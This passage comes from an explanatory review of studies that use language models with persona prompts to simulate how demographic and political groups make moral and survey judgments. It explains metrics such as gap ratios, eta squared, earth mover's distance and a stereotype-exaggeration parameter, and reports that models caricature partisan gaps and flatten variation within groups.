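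The exact label for a group also affects whether the model answers. On the attitude questionnaires, GPT-4 refused five times as often for "black person" as for "african american person", and three times as often for "homosexual person" as for "gay person". If a researcher discards the refusals, the group's average is based only on the questions the model answered.

### Three ways to obtain a spread of answers

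Once the prompt is fixed, the researcher can read the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters, run the prompt repeatedly, or ask the model to state percentages. The results of repeated runs closely match the letter probabilities, so they have any faults those probabilities have. In Lutz and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B gave a single option a probability above 0.999 in 88% of cases, so running it 100 times would usually produce the same answer 100 times.

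*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared letter probabilities and stated percentages with a third method, in which the model writes 30 answers in one reply, as if 30 group members had responded. The questions covered American opinions, attitudes in different countries and interest in books. The paper scored the results by total variation distance, the share of people who would have to change their answer for two distributions to match. On the Pew question about God and morality, 54.8% of Americans chose "important". A model that always gives that answer agrees with the majority but has a distance of 0.452.

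The table gives the average distance from the human answers, so lower is better. Anthropic did not provide letter probabilities for its models.

| Model | Letter probabilities | String of 30 answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Opus | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Claude Haiku | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |

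The letter probabilities did worse than giving every option an equal share, which would have scored 0.363. Stated percentages were best for every model. Meister and colleagues call the difference between the last two columns the "knowledge-to-simulation gap" and express it as a percentage. For Claude Opus, it is 0.325/0.226 − 1, or 44%, and for GPT-4 it is 21%. Part of this gap is due to the short string, because even 30 draws from the true human distribution would differ from that distribution by 0.115 on average.

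A test with a biased coin helps to explain the poor letter probabilities. The researchers told the model how often the coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip, but the model's probabilities for "H" and "T" were far off. Its stated percentages and its strings of 30 flips were much closer to the correct rate. So a model can have the right information and still fail to produce single answers at the right rate.

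The likely reason is that a model can describe a group correctly by giving high probability to one particular text, but to simulate one member it has to spread its probability across the possible answers in the same proportions as the group. Training from human feedback tends to concentrate that probability on one or two answers. Meister and colleagues leave the full explanation open. They advise getting the percentages from the model and drawing simulated answers from them with a separate random sampler.

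Stated percentages are best understood as the model's guess about a group. On the American and book questions, GPT-4 did better than people given the same task, with an average distance of 0.204 compared with their 0.250. But the human standard is low, given how much people exaggerate the moral gap between liberals and conservatives.

Later work mostly supports asking models to state percentages. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on ten open models and four surveys of political attitudes, with 32 million simulated answers. Stated percentages matched subgroups well in every survey, and letter probabilities often did worse. Having a model reason before answering did not consistently improve the results. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found an exception in models specially trained on human behaviour. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when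 its distribution came from repeated runs and last when it stated the distribution.

None of these studies was specifically about moral judgment. Changing the method also does not fix every problem, since Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that models ignored one of two attributes about equally often under all three methods.

### Why repeated runs are not different people

A thousand runs of the prompt "You are a conservative person" are a thousand draws from one probability distribution, not the answers of a thousand different conservatives. More runs give a more precise estimate of that distribution, but no information about how conservatives differ from each other, because the prompt doesn't specify the faith, age and upbringing that make real conservatives disagree. The model's distribution could in principle match that of conservatives' answers, and repeated runs would then resemble a sample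 of conservatives. This match would have to be checked against human data, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

The spread of a simulated group's answers depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program favours the most likely token. At temperature T, an answer with original probability p gets a probability proportional to p^(1/T). If simulated conservatives choose between two answers with probabilities of 65% and 35%, lowering T from 1 to 0.1 changes these to 99.8% and 0.2%, making the group almost unanimous even though its description has not changed.

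The spread also depends on which company made the model. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave the MFQ to 15 models under 100 personas, which were character descriptions rather than demographic labels. They asked each question ten times per persona at a temperature of 0.1. On the 0-to-5 scale, the average standard deviation between repeats was about 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 0.3 for Grok 4, and model family accounted for nearly all of the differences between models on this measure. Real liberals and conservatives had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.1 on the early MFQ, even though their scores were averaged over several items, which reduces the spread.

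Changing the persona had a much steadier effect. The standard deviation of the 100 personas' average ratings ranged from 0.66 to 1.04 across the 15 models. To simulate variation within a group, it therefore makes more sense to write many different personas, ideally one for each real respondent, as *Answering the persona, not the person* and Ahnert and colleagues do.

Even then, *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) points out, a simulated population can match the distribution of human answers to every question while containing combinations of answers that no real person gave. Suppose half of a group accepts both abortion and euthanasia and the other half rejects both. A simulation that draws each answer separately from the correct percentages will match the group on each question, but half of its members will accept one practice and reject the other, which nobody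 in the real group does.

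## Measuring whether a simulated group matches the real one

Researchers can compare each simulated group's average and spread with the human figures in several ways, each of which misses some kinds of error.

### Averages, gaps and spreads

In an invented example, two groups of people, equal in size, rate an act on a scale from 1 to 5. The first group averages 2.6 and the second 3.2, with a standard deviation of 0.9 within each. A model simulates both groups and produces averages of 2.3 and 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each.

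| Invented example | People | Simulation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 2.9 | 2.9 | error 0 |
| Average of group 1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | error −0.3 |
| Average of group 2 | 3.2 | 3.5 | error +0.3 |
| Gap between the groups | 0.6 | 1.2 | ratio 2.0 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 0.9 | 0.5 | ratio 0.56 |
| Standard deviation of everyone | 0.95 | 0.78 | ratio 0.82 |
| Share of variance explained by group | 10% | 59% | difference +49 points |

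Three of the measures need only simple formulas. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a real group, and μ̂ and σ̂ are those of the simulated group:

Error in the group mean = μ̂ − μ

Gap ratio = (μ̂₂ − μ̂₁) / (μ₂ − μ₁)

Ratio of standard deviations = σ̂ / σ

A perfect simulation has errors of 0 and ratios of 1. A gap ratio above 1 indicates caricature, where the simulation exaggerates the difference between the groups, and a negative gap ratio means that it puts the groups in the wrong order. A ratio of standard deviations below 1 indicates flattening, where simulated members of a group resemble each other more than real members do.

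The share of variance explained by group, or η² ("eta squared"), takes one more step:

η² = B / (B + W)

B is the variance of the group averages around the overall average, and W is the average variance within the groups. With two groups of equal size, B is the square of half the gap. For the people in the example, B = 0.3² = 0.09 and W = 0.9² = 0.81, so η² is 0.09/0.90, or 10%. For the simulation, B = 0.6² = 0.36 and W = 0.5² = 0.25, so η² is 0.36/0.61, or 59%.

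If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a random member of group 2 outscores a random member of group 1 in 68% of pairs among the real people and in 96% of pairs in the simulation. A researcher who compared only the overall averages would miss this difference, because the averages match perfectly. The simulation's overall standard deviation also looks reasonable, because the wider gap between the simulated groups makes up for some of the variation missing within them.

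Caricature and flattening both raise η², so you can't tell from a high value alone which one caused it. In the example, doubling the gap alone would raise η² from 10% to 31%, and shrinking the standard deviation alone would raise it to 26%. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) reports all three figures for simulated Democrats and Republicans. On one survey of policy opinions, the gap ratios were fairly close, at 1.84 for Qwen3.8-27B and 2.23 for GPT-6.1-Sol. But the share of variance explained by party was 3.2 times the human share for Qwen and 7.6 times for GPT-6.1-Sol. Much of that difference comes from flattening, since the standard deviation within parties was 91% of the human one for Qwen and only 41% for GPT-6.1-Sol.

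Ratios become unstable when the human figure is close to zero. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a World Values Survey question about whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people. The share of respondents at the high end of the scale differed between education levels by less than 5 percentage points among real people and by 74 points in a simulation with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the gap ratio was about 16. If the human gap had been 1 point, the ratio would have been 74, although the simulation would have been hardly any worse. It therefore helps to report the difference as well. For η², Chen and colleagues subtract the human value from the model's, which gives +0.49 in the invented example. They also count a split between groups as spurious if the human gap is at most 10 points and the simulated gap is at least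 25.

The result also depends on whether B is divided by the simulation's variance or the human variance. The 59% in the example is a share of the simulation's own variance, which is smaller than the human variance. Dividing the simulation's B by the total human variance gives 0.36/0.90, or 40%. The choice can change which model looks worse. *Answering the persona, not the person* matched each simulated respondent to a real participant in the European Social Survey and measured how much of the variance in their attitudes the whole profile explained. As a share of each source's own variance, the profile explained 73% for GPT-5-mini, 70% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19% for people. As a share of human variance, Gemini was further off, at 62% compared with 47% for GPT-5-mini. The order changes because GPT-5-mini's answers varied less overall than Gemini's. Dividing by the simulation's own variance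 is better for judging how predictable the simulated people are, and dividing by the human variance is better for judging how far apart the model puts people with different profiles.

All of these measures treat answers as numbers, which is reasonable for a scale from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable" but not for a choice among unordered options. For those choices, Chen and colleagues use Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two sets of categories are associated and doesn't require numeric codes. The Moral Machine yields nine preferences at once, so Kim and colleagues summarize them with a different measure, Moral Decision Distance.

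### Comparing whole distributions

Averages and standard deviations don't fully describe how a group answers. If half a group condemns an act and the other half approves of it, the average falls in the middle of the scale, which nobody chose. The earth mover's distance (EMD), another name for the Wasserstein distance that Lutz and colleagues used, compares all the answers by measuring how many would have to shift, and how far, for one group's distribution to match the other's. Shifting 10% of the answers by two points adds as much to the distance as shifting 20% by one point.

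On a scale with K ordered options, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the model's shares and q₁, q₂ and so on the human shares. For each option except the last, add up the shares to that point on both sides and take the difference. The EMD is the sum of the sizes of these differences:

EMD = Σ |(p₁ + … + p_k) − (q₁ + … + q_k)|, for k from 1 to K − 1

The largest possible EMD is K − 1, when everyone is at one end of the scale in one distribution and at the other end in the other. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives a similarity score between 0 and 1:

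s = 1 − EMD/(K − 1)

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, used this score for 23 open models that rated how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. To isolate the effect of a persona, they subtracted the score of the unconditioned model on the same text, against the same subgroup:

Δs = s(with persona) − s(unconditioned)

A positive Δs means that the persona moved the model's answers closer to those of the group it names.

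One of their texts is a crude Reddit comment about laws on what women can do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated it on a five-point scale from A, "not offensive at all", to E, "very offensive". The model was Llama 70B. These ratings measure offensiveness, but the same scoring would work for moral judgments. The mean rating in the table counts A to E as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean rating | s against men | s against women |
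|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.375 | – | – |
| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0.375 | – | – |
| Model, no persona | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Model, man profile | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Model, woman profile | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The running totals are 0.12, 0.58, 0.86 and 0.99 for the man profile and 0, 0.50, 1 and 1 for the real men. The differences add up to 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.14 + 0.01 = 0.35, so s = 1 − 0.35/4 = 0.91.

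Both profiles worked as measured by Δs. The man profile raised the score against men by about 0.15, and the woman profile raised the score against women by about 0.03. But the profiles created a gap of 0.31 between the mean ratings for men and women, while the real men and women had the same mean rating. The woman profile also moved the model's mean rating from 0.62 to 0.05, which is further from the women's true mean of 0.375. The score for women still rose because half of them chose A, and the profile moved most of the model's probability to A.

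The model predicted these women's ratings better when told that it was a man than when told that it was a woman. The man profile scores 0.80 against the women's ratings, and the woman profile scores 0.67.

With four raters in each group, this example can't establish much about men and women in general. If the one woman who chose E had chosen A instead, the woman profile would have scored 0.92. Averaging over thousands of texts, as Occhipinti and colleagues do, removes much of this noise, but small groups can still distort a comparison between groups. Ratings from several people usually cover several points on the scale, so most predictions will be fairly close to some of them, but a prediction is much less likely to be close to a single rating. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis with one randomly chosen rating per group and text, averaged over 20 draws. They also checked how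 often the model's most likely answer was the group's most common one, since a model cannot improve that figure just by spreading its probability more widely.

### How a high correlation can hide failure

Studies of moral judgment often report the correlation between a model's ratings and average human ratings across many situations. A correlation measures whether two lists of numbers rise and fall together, so it doesn't change if every number in one list is increased by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. If people rate three acts at −2, 0 and 1 and a model rates them at −4, 0 and 2, the correlation is 1, although the model's ratings are double the human ones.

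Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises research led by Matthew Grizzard that found this kind of error. His team had two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, predict how people would judge 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, and compared the predictions with average ratings from 940 people. The predictions correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse. They also used few distinct scores, nine for one model and 16 for the other, while the human averages took 57 different values. A model could therefore give the same score to situations that people judged quite differently.

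More recent models have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 144 scenarios from 727 Americans on a scale from −4 to 4. These ratings had correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 with those of four models. GPT-5 had the highest correlation, but its mean squared error was 1.00, a typical error of one point, while Qwen-3-32B had the smallest, at 0.57. GPT-3.5 had a correlation of 0.93 despite a mean squared error of 1.92, a typical error of about 1.4 points. Unlike Grizzard's team, Dillion and colleagues found no general tendency for GPT-5 or Qwen to judge too harshly or too leniently.

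For persona prompts, these correlations are even less informative. Moral judgments vary far more between situations than between groups, so the judgments of a model that ignored the persona would still correlate strongly with those of both groups. Calculating the gap between the groups for each situation and comparing the simulated gaps with the human ones would be more useful. Even then, a model that doubled every gap would have a correlation of 1. Reporting the slope of a line fitted to predict the simulated gaps from the human ones would reveal the exaggeration, because the slope would be 2.

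### The unconditioned model and a neutral prompt

Δs already includes a comparison with the unconditioned model. The comparison has to use the subgroup's ratings, not the whole population's, because a model with no persona can be closer to some groups than to others.

But a positive Δs may have nothing to do with the group. In the offensiveness example, the unconditioned model rated the comment as much more offensive than either men or women did. Almost any added text that moderately lowered the rating would have raised both scores. One way to detect this is to compare two shifts:

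Shift in the model = mean with the persona − mean without it

Shift in people = mean of the subgroup − mean of everyone

The second shift is 0 for both men and women, since both average 0.375. The model's shifts are −0.26 for the man profile and −0.57 for the woman profile, and the difference between them is a spurious gender gap. A shift of about −0.24 for both profiles would have corrected the model's general bias.

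A neutral prompt in several wordings, like the "helpful assistant" controls of Luz de Araujo and Roth, helps separate the effect of naming a group from the effect of adding text. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) lacked this control. In a game where players could cooperate or not, adding any of the tested persona texts reversed the model's choice in one version of the game. The researchers had not tried a meaningless text of the same length, punctuation and position, so they could not tell whether the model had responded to the persona or just to a change in the prompt's format.

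The persona prompt also needs to be tested in several wordings. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) worded the same demographic prompt in three ways and compared the range of scores with the range across four designs of simulated participant. For DeepSeek V3.2, rewording changed the score by 1.3 percentage points in one study and 13.3 in another, while the designs differed by 8.1 and 24.4 points. For Mistral Nemo, rewording had about half to three quarters as much effect as changing the design. A researcher who tried only one wording of each design could easily pick the wrong design.

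Researchers also have to distinguish the effect of rewording from chance variation. When Chen and colleagues ran identical prompts twice, 1.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to American survey questions changed, as did 2.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of answers in both models, and writing the demographic profile as a sentence instead of a list changed about 9%. These changes are several times larger than those between identical runs, and repeating the same prompt would not reveal them.

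### Simple statistical baselines

A similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline. On a five-point scale, a guess that gives every option 20% always has an s of at least 0.5, and often much higher. In the offensiveness example, this guess scores 0.85 against the women's ratings, while the woman profile scores only 0.67.

In the invented example, the simulation also represents each group less accurately than a baseline that doesn't distinguish the groups at all. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, each simulated group has a high s against its real counterpart, about 0.90, but using the answers of the whole human population for both groups would score 0.925.

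Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison for individual answers. They fitted four baselines on one half of the real respondents and tested them on people from the other half:

- The most common answer to the question.
- A lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with similar demographics.
- A logistic regression on the demographics in the prompt.
- A random forest, which combines 300 decision trees built from the same demographics.

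On ten questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey of social attitudes, the lookup table predicted 58.9% of answers correctly and logistic regression 62.2%. The best of the four language models only matched the lookup table. On 16 questions from the World Values Survey, including how justifiable it is to avoid a fare or claim benefits wrongly, the lookup table predicted 38.8% correctly and no language model reached 28%. Giving partial credit for near misses did not put the language models ahead.

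These baselines had an arguably unfair advantage because they used thousands of human answers to the same questions, and people mostly turn to simulation when they have no such answers. A simulation that loses to the lookup table may therefore still be useful for a new question. But it is a poor substitute for existing data, and its accuracy can't come from any special insight into the people it describes. For a new question, a simulation should at least beat an even spread and the unconditioned model, neither of which needs human answers to make a prediction.

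A baseline can also show what a measure misses. Bang and colleagues included one that used no language model. It drew each answer at random according to the real percentages for the respondent's party. Apart from sampling error, this method gets every party's average and spread right on every question, but the correlations between opinions on different issues were only about half as strong as among real people. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* describes this kind of mismatch.

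### The human floor

Even a perfect simulation would not match the human data exactly, because another sample of real people would not match it either. The mismatch between two samples from the same group is the human floor, the lowest mismatch a simulation can be expected to reach. To estimate it, researchers split their human data at random and score one half against the other, as if one half were the simulation.

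Dillion and colleagues did this 1,000 times and found that the average ratings from the two halves differed by 0.23 points per scenario. The difference was statistically significant every time, so a significant difference between a model and people is not enough to show that the model is wrong in any way that matters. The model's error has to be well above the difference between the two halves. GPT-5's typical error of about one point appears to be, although the two figures average the errors in slightly different ways.

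How much two human samples differ from each other depends on the measure. In Bang and colleagues' data, comparing one human sample with another gave gap ratios between 0.98 and 1.09 and ratios of standard deviations between 1.00 and 1.04, but the ratio for the share of variance explained by party went up to 1.20. The simulated gap ratios ranged from 1.39 to 2.23, all clearly outside the human range. A simulation with a ratio of 1.15 for the share of variance explained by party would not have been clearly outside the human range for that measure.

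The floor depends heavily on sample size. If the standard deviation is σ and each sample has n people, the averages of two samples from the same group will typically differ by about 0.8 × σ × √(2/n). In the invented example, where σ is 0.9, that is 0.10 points with 100 people per group, and the simulation's error of 0.3 is three times as large. With four people per group, as in the offensiveness example, the typical difference would be 0.51 points, so an error of 0.3 would be no evidence of failure. Gaps between groups are harder to measure than averages because both groups contribute sampling error. With 100 people in each group, the gap in a second human sample would typically differ by 0.14 points from the 0.6 measured in the first.

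Predictions about individuals need a different standard because people with the same profile disagree. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, the estimated average answer for each profile had a correlation of only 0.44 with the matched people's answers. Respondents simulated with Gemini reached 0.28 and those simulated with GPT-5-mini reached 0.26, which are low correlations but should be judged against 0.44 rather than 1.

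## Political personas and exaggerated moral gaps

Political labels produce some of the largest shifts in simulated moral judgments, mostly in the direction that research on people predicts. Liu and colleagues gave each persona one of four ideologies, combining left or right with libertarian or authoritarian. When GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick judged everyday disputes under these personas, authoritarian-right personas put the most blame on the person telling the story and libertarian-left personas put the least. Conservative personas also gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity, and liberal personas to care and fairness.

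Real liberals and conservatives differ in much the same way on the MFQ, so the direction of the gap is plausible. Judging its size would require answers to the same questions from human liberals and conservatives, which Liu and colleagues did not have.

### Predicting the answers of Republicans and Democrats

*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares six models' predictions of what Republicans and Democrats think with the answers of real party supporters. The models date from 2023 and 2024. One set of human answers came from the 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats among 919 people who had filled in the MFQ. The other came from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of American voters, and covered ten issues such as health insurance, defence spending and abortion. The ANES results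 concern political attitudes rather than moral judgment in general.

The prompts asked the models how far "the Republicans" or "the Democrats" would agree with a statement, or how relevant a consideration would be to their thinking. A persona prompt would instead have asked the model to answer as one Republican or Democrat. A model could describe Republicans in stereotypes but play an individual Republican fairly well, or the other way round. When asked about a party, a model may also describe the party's official line, which can be more extreme than the views of its ordinary supporters.

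Jeoung and colleagues took their measures from a theory of stereotypes. According to this theory, people judge a group by its most distinctive traits, even if few members have them. The representativeness of an answer is the ratio

R = P(answer | group) / P(answer | other group)

Red hair, for example, occurs in about 10% of people of Irish descent and less than 2% of the world's population, a ratio above 5. This makes it highly representative of people of Irish descent, even though about nine in ten of them don't have it.

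The same can happen on a survey scale. The most common Republican answer on defence spending was 4, the midpoint, which 28% chose. The most representative answer was 6, which Republicans gave 2.36 times as often as Democrats. GPT-3.5 put Republicans at 6.7 on average, when their real average was 4.69. On a scale from liberal to conservative, where the most common Republican answer was also the most representative, its error was 0.89 points, compared with 2.01 on defence spending. That fits the theory, but two questions are weak evidence for it.

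To measure exaggeration, Jeoung and colleagues used this equation:

predicted Republican mean = (1 + γ) × real Republican mean − γ × real Democratic mean

Solving for γ (gamma) makes it easier to interpret:

γ = (predicted Republican mean − real Republican mean) / (real Republican mean − real Democratic mean)

On health insurance, where 1 means a government plan and 7 means private insurance, real Republicans averaged 4.90 and real Democrats 3.10, a gap of 1.80. GPT-3.5 predicted 6.90 for Republicans, which is 2.00 too far from Democrats, so γ is 2.00/1.80 = 1.11. A γ of 0 means the prediction was right, and a negative γ means it put Republicans too close to Democrats or even on the other side of them.

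The table gives the average γ for each model. The last row comes from ANES respondents who placed the two parties on the same scales.

| | ANES (political attitudes) | MFQ (moral concerns) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | −0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| People | 0.44 | – |

All six models exaggerated the Republican position on political issues more than people did. For every model except Qwen, γ was lower on moral concerns than on political issues. Llama 3 8B was the only model that did not exaggerate moral concerns on average, because it rated Republicans too low on loyalty, authority and purity. Its γ averaged −0.33 across the five concerns with a standard deviation of 2.18, so the average combines large errors in both directions.

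The averages for the other models also hide a lot of variation. Jeoung and colleagues break down the results of four models by concern:

| γ on the MFQ | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | −0.55 | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.13 | −0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.22 | 0.09 | −0.16 |
| GPT-4 | −0.44 | −0.49 | 2.14 | 1.25 | 0.48 |
| Gemini Pro | −0.04 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.49 | −0.40 |

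GPT-4 greatly overstated how much Republicans value loyalty and authority, but it also overstated their concern for care and fairness. None of the four models portrayed Republicans as notably callous, whereas people do. When Americans guessed how relevant care is to a typical conservative, their guesses had a γ of 1.7 by the same formula.

### The Democratic side of the gap

Because γ describes only the Republican side, a model can get Republicans right, make Democrats too liberal, and still have a γ of 0. Llama 2 came close to this on authority, where its γ was −0.13. The published figures imply that real Republicans averaged about 4.28 on the six-point scale and real Democrats about 3.64. Llama 2 was nearly right for Republicans, at 4.20, but predicted 3.08 for Democrats. Its gap was therefore 1.12 points instead of 0.64, a gap ratio of 1.75. The same calculation for care, where its γ was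 −0.55, gives a gap ratio of about 2.7.

If γ for Democrats measures how far the model pushes them away from Republicans, the two values determine the gap ratio:

gap ratio = 1 + γ (Republicans) + γ (Democrats)

GPT-4 was also less accurate about Democrats on the ANES questions, placing them about one and a half points too far to the left and Republicans about half a point too far to the right. Changing the temperature from 0 to 2 had little effect on either error. Some of these models therefore moved the parties further apart than the γ values in the first table indicate.

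The ANES comparison, by contrast, may overstate how much models exaggerate. Judging by its respondent counts, nearly 30,000 for health insurance, Jeoung and colleagues appear to have pooled decades of surveys. American parties have moved apart over that time, so a model that described today's parties accurately would seem to exaggerate their differences. The MFQ answers come from one research project published in 2019, so this problem hardly affects them.

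The human average of 0.44 also depends heavily on one question, about women's rights, where people made their largest error by placing Republicans about 0.9 points too far to the right. Because the real gap between the parties was only 0.27 points, γ came to 3.26 on that question. Without it, the human average falls to 0.13 and GPT-4's rises to 1.00, so people placed Republicans about right on most issues, while GPT-4 did not.

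### Warnings, reasons and second attempts

Jeoung and colleagues tried three ways to make the models stereotype less. They added a warning before the question that explained the bias, asked the model for reasons, or gave the model its first answer along with the warning and told it to revise the answer.

They scored the results with another measure, κ (kappa). It takes the answer that is most representative of Republicans in the model's predictions, and divides its representativeness ratio in those predictions by the share of real Republicans who give that answer. A high κ means that the model reserves an answer for Republicans although few real Republicans choose it. These are the values for the MFQ, where the figure for real people was 23.3:

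| Model | Original prompt | Warning | Reasons | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 191.6 | 57.3 | 67.0 | 39.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.7 | 29.4 | 36.5 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4 | 157.4 | 47.9 | 48.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 58.6 | 43.4 | 51.5 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.5 | 13.6 | 21.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 10.0 |

All three changes reduced κ in the four models that started well above the human value, and revision worked best in three of them. In the other two models, which started below the human value, some changes raised κ slightly. On the ANES questions, asking for reasons brought the largest reduction overall.

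However, a lower κ does not guarantee a more accurate gap. Qwen had the highest γ of the six models on the MFQ, but its κ was lower than that of real people even with the original prompt. Jeoung and colleagues scored the three remedies only by κ, so their results do not show whether any remedy brought the simulated parties closer together.

### Political personas in the Moral Machine

Kim and colleagues had the models answer as members of a group. For each of seven attributes (age, education, gender, income, politics, religion and culture), they used two contrasting personas, such as a person with a PhD and one whose education ended with high school. Each persona prompt named the attribute and then added: "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona." GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 (June 2023) and Llama 2 7B judged 10,000 Moral Machine scenarios under each of the 14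 personas and once with no persona.

For each persona, the researchers calculated the nine preferences that Awad and colleagues had measured in people, each on a scale from −1 to 1. To compare two contrasting personas, they defined Moral Decision Distance (MDD) as the straight-line distance between the two sets of preferences:

MDD = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₉ − b₉)²]

Here a₁ to a₉ are the preferences of one persona and b₁ to b₉ those of the other. An MDD of 0 means the two personas have identical preferences. Since the differences are squared, the MDD measures how far apart two personas are but not in which direction. Chance differences also add up instead of cancelling out, so even two runs of the same persona would usually have an MDD slightly above 0.

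For GPT-4o, the MDD between the conservative and progressive personas was 0.48, the largest of its seven distances. Much of this distance came from social status, the preference that the progressive persona reversed. If all nine preferences had contributed equally, each would have differed by 0.16, or eight percentage points in how often the model spared one side.

Among real people, age and gender produced the largest distances and politics only a small one. Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o applied a political stereotype, in which conservatives respect rank and authority and progressives do not. MFQ data support something like this stereotype, but the difference did not carry over into real conservatives' and progressives' choices about car accidents. The model in effect created a moral divide instead of widening an existing one.

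The political distance also stood out for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, though their distances for the other attributes were also larger than GPT-4o's. The Llama 2 result deserves little weight because the model made a clear choice in 93% of scenarios with no persona, but in only 36% as a progressive and 7% as a conservative. Its preferences as a conservative therefore come from about 720 answers, and the scenarios where it made a clear choice may differ from the rest. GPT-4o made a clear choice in more than 92% of scenarios under both political personas.

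### Whether the personas brought the models closer to people

Kim and colleagues also measured how far each persona's nine preferences were from those of the matching human group. Lower numbers are better.

| Persona | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.852 | 1.015 | 1.225 |
| Older | 0.707 | 0.771 | 1.278 |
| Younger | 0.954 | 0.894 | 1.315 |
| Less educated | 0.869 | 0.931 | 1.242 |
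| More educated | 0.884 | 0.867 | 1.179 |
| Woman | 0.878 | 0.915 | 1.177 |
| Man | 0.736 | 0.860 | 1.278 |
| Higher income | 0.912 | 0.862 | 1.212 |
| Lower income | 0.847 | 0.976 | 1.122 |
| Conservative | 0.901 | 1.077 | 1.174 |
| Progressive | 1.160 | 0.994 | 1.259 |
| Not religious | 0.806 | 0.929 | 1.300 |
| Very religious | 0.962 | 0.945 | 1.313 |
| Western | 0.837 | 0.783 | 1.095 |
| Eastern | 0.717 | 0.694 | 1.180 |

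Only six of GPT-4o's 14 personas have a lower distance than the model with no persona. Even for those six, the table cannot show that the persona helped, because the two distances are measured against different groups of people. The 0.852 for the model with no persona is its distance from all human participants, while the male persona's 0.736 is its distance from men. The model with no persona may already have been 0.736 from men, or closer. A fair test would compare the model with no persona to each subgroup separately, as Occhipinti and colleagues did for ratings of offensiveness.

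The progressive persona is an exception because its distance, 1.160, is so much higher than 0.852. By the triangle inequality, the unconditioned model's distance from real progressives is at most 0.852 plus the distance between progressives and people in general. The persona could have helped only if this second distance were more than 0.308. That is very unlikely because real conservatives and progressives differed so little, so the persona almost certainly moved GPT-4o away from real progressives. The conservative persona's distance, 0.901, is too close to 0.852 to tell whether that persona helped.

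GPT-3.5 improved with 13 of 14 personas. These included older and younger people, men and women, and rich and poor, which suggests that the improvement came from having a persona at all and not from the particular group. Kim and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 shifted some preferences in the same direction for nearly every persona, for example towards saving fit people and pedestrians. A neutral prompt of similar length could have shown how much of the improvement depended on the group.

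The distances in the table are also larger than the distance of 0.48 between GPT-4o's two political personas. In these dilemmas, exaggerated partisanship was a smaller problem for GPT-4o than its general distance from human choices.

### Simulated liberals with high scores for authority

An older study, *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), found almost the opposite of exaggeration. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu ran psychology surveys about 1,000 times each with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation. In one survey, the model stated its political orientation and then rated how relevant the five moral concerns are to right and wrong.

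The model nearly always chose whichever political orientation was listed last. When the options ran from liberal to conservative, it called itself strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs, and when the order was reversed, it called itself strongly liberal in 99.3%. The order of the options, rather than a persona prompt, therefore determined the politics of the simulated liberals and conservatives. Still, the stated orientation was part of the text when the model answered the moral questions, so it could influence those answers much as a persona can.

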